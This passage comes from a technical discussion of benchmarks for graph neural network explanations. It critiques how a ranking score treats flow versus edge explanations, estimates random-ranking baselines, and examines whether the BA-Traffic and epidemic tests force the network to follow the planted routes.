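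The measure scores flow explanations higher than edge explanations even when both are perfect. Each graph has exactly three routes, two of one type and one of the other. Suppose each route uses two edges and no two routes share an edge. A perfect edge explanation must then select six of the 38 directed edges, so it scores 1 − 6/38 = 0.84. A three-layer network has at least 500 walks on such a graph, because a walk can pause at a node or turn back. If one walk represents each route, a perfect flow explanation scores at least 1 − 3/500 = 0.994.

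Even random rankings of flows and edges would get different scores. Finding all three particular items in a random ranking of 500 means going through about 75% of the list on average, which gives a score of about 0.25. Finding six among 38 means going through about 88%, which gives a score of about 0.12. The comparison between flow and edge methods therefore doesn't show how much better the flow methods are at ranking. Comparing flow methods with each other on the same graphs is fairer, since they all rank the same items. Dividing each method's improvement over a random ranking by the largest improvement possible for its type of item would make edges and flows easier to compare.

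The network may not use the planted routes, either. If the node features mark each entry and exit by type of traffic, the network could count the bike and car markings without tracking which entry leads to which exit. Since there are always three routes, it could also stop after finding two of the same type. If both classes had the same roads and markings but different connections between entries and exits, the network would have to follow the routes to tell the classes apart. The two traffic models have this structure, since the same four roads are active in both and only the pairing differs.

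BA-Traffic still has an important advantage over ordinary fidelity tests, because it evaluates flow explanations without turning them into edge scores. The epidemic test evaluates walk explanations the same way. An explanation that contained the right edges but in the wrong routes could fail either test, but would pass a test that evaluated only edges.

Among the more recent methods described earlier, He and colleagues' walk search was tested by counting complete routes. Shin and colleagues used infection data from Faber and colleagues but scored individual edges, and the tests of Liu and Xie's method and of FSX measured only changes in predictions. These last three tests don't show whether an explanation has found the right walks.
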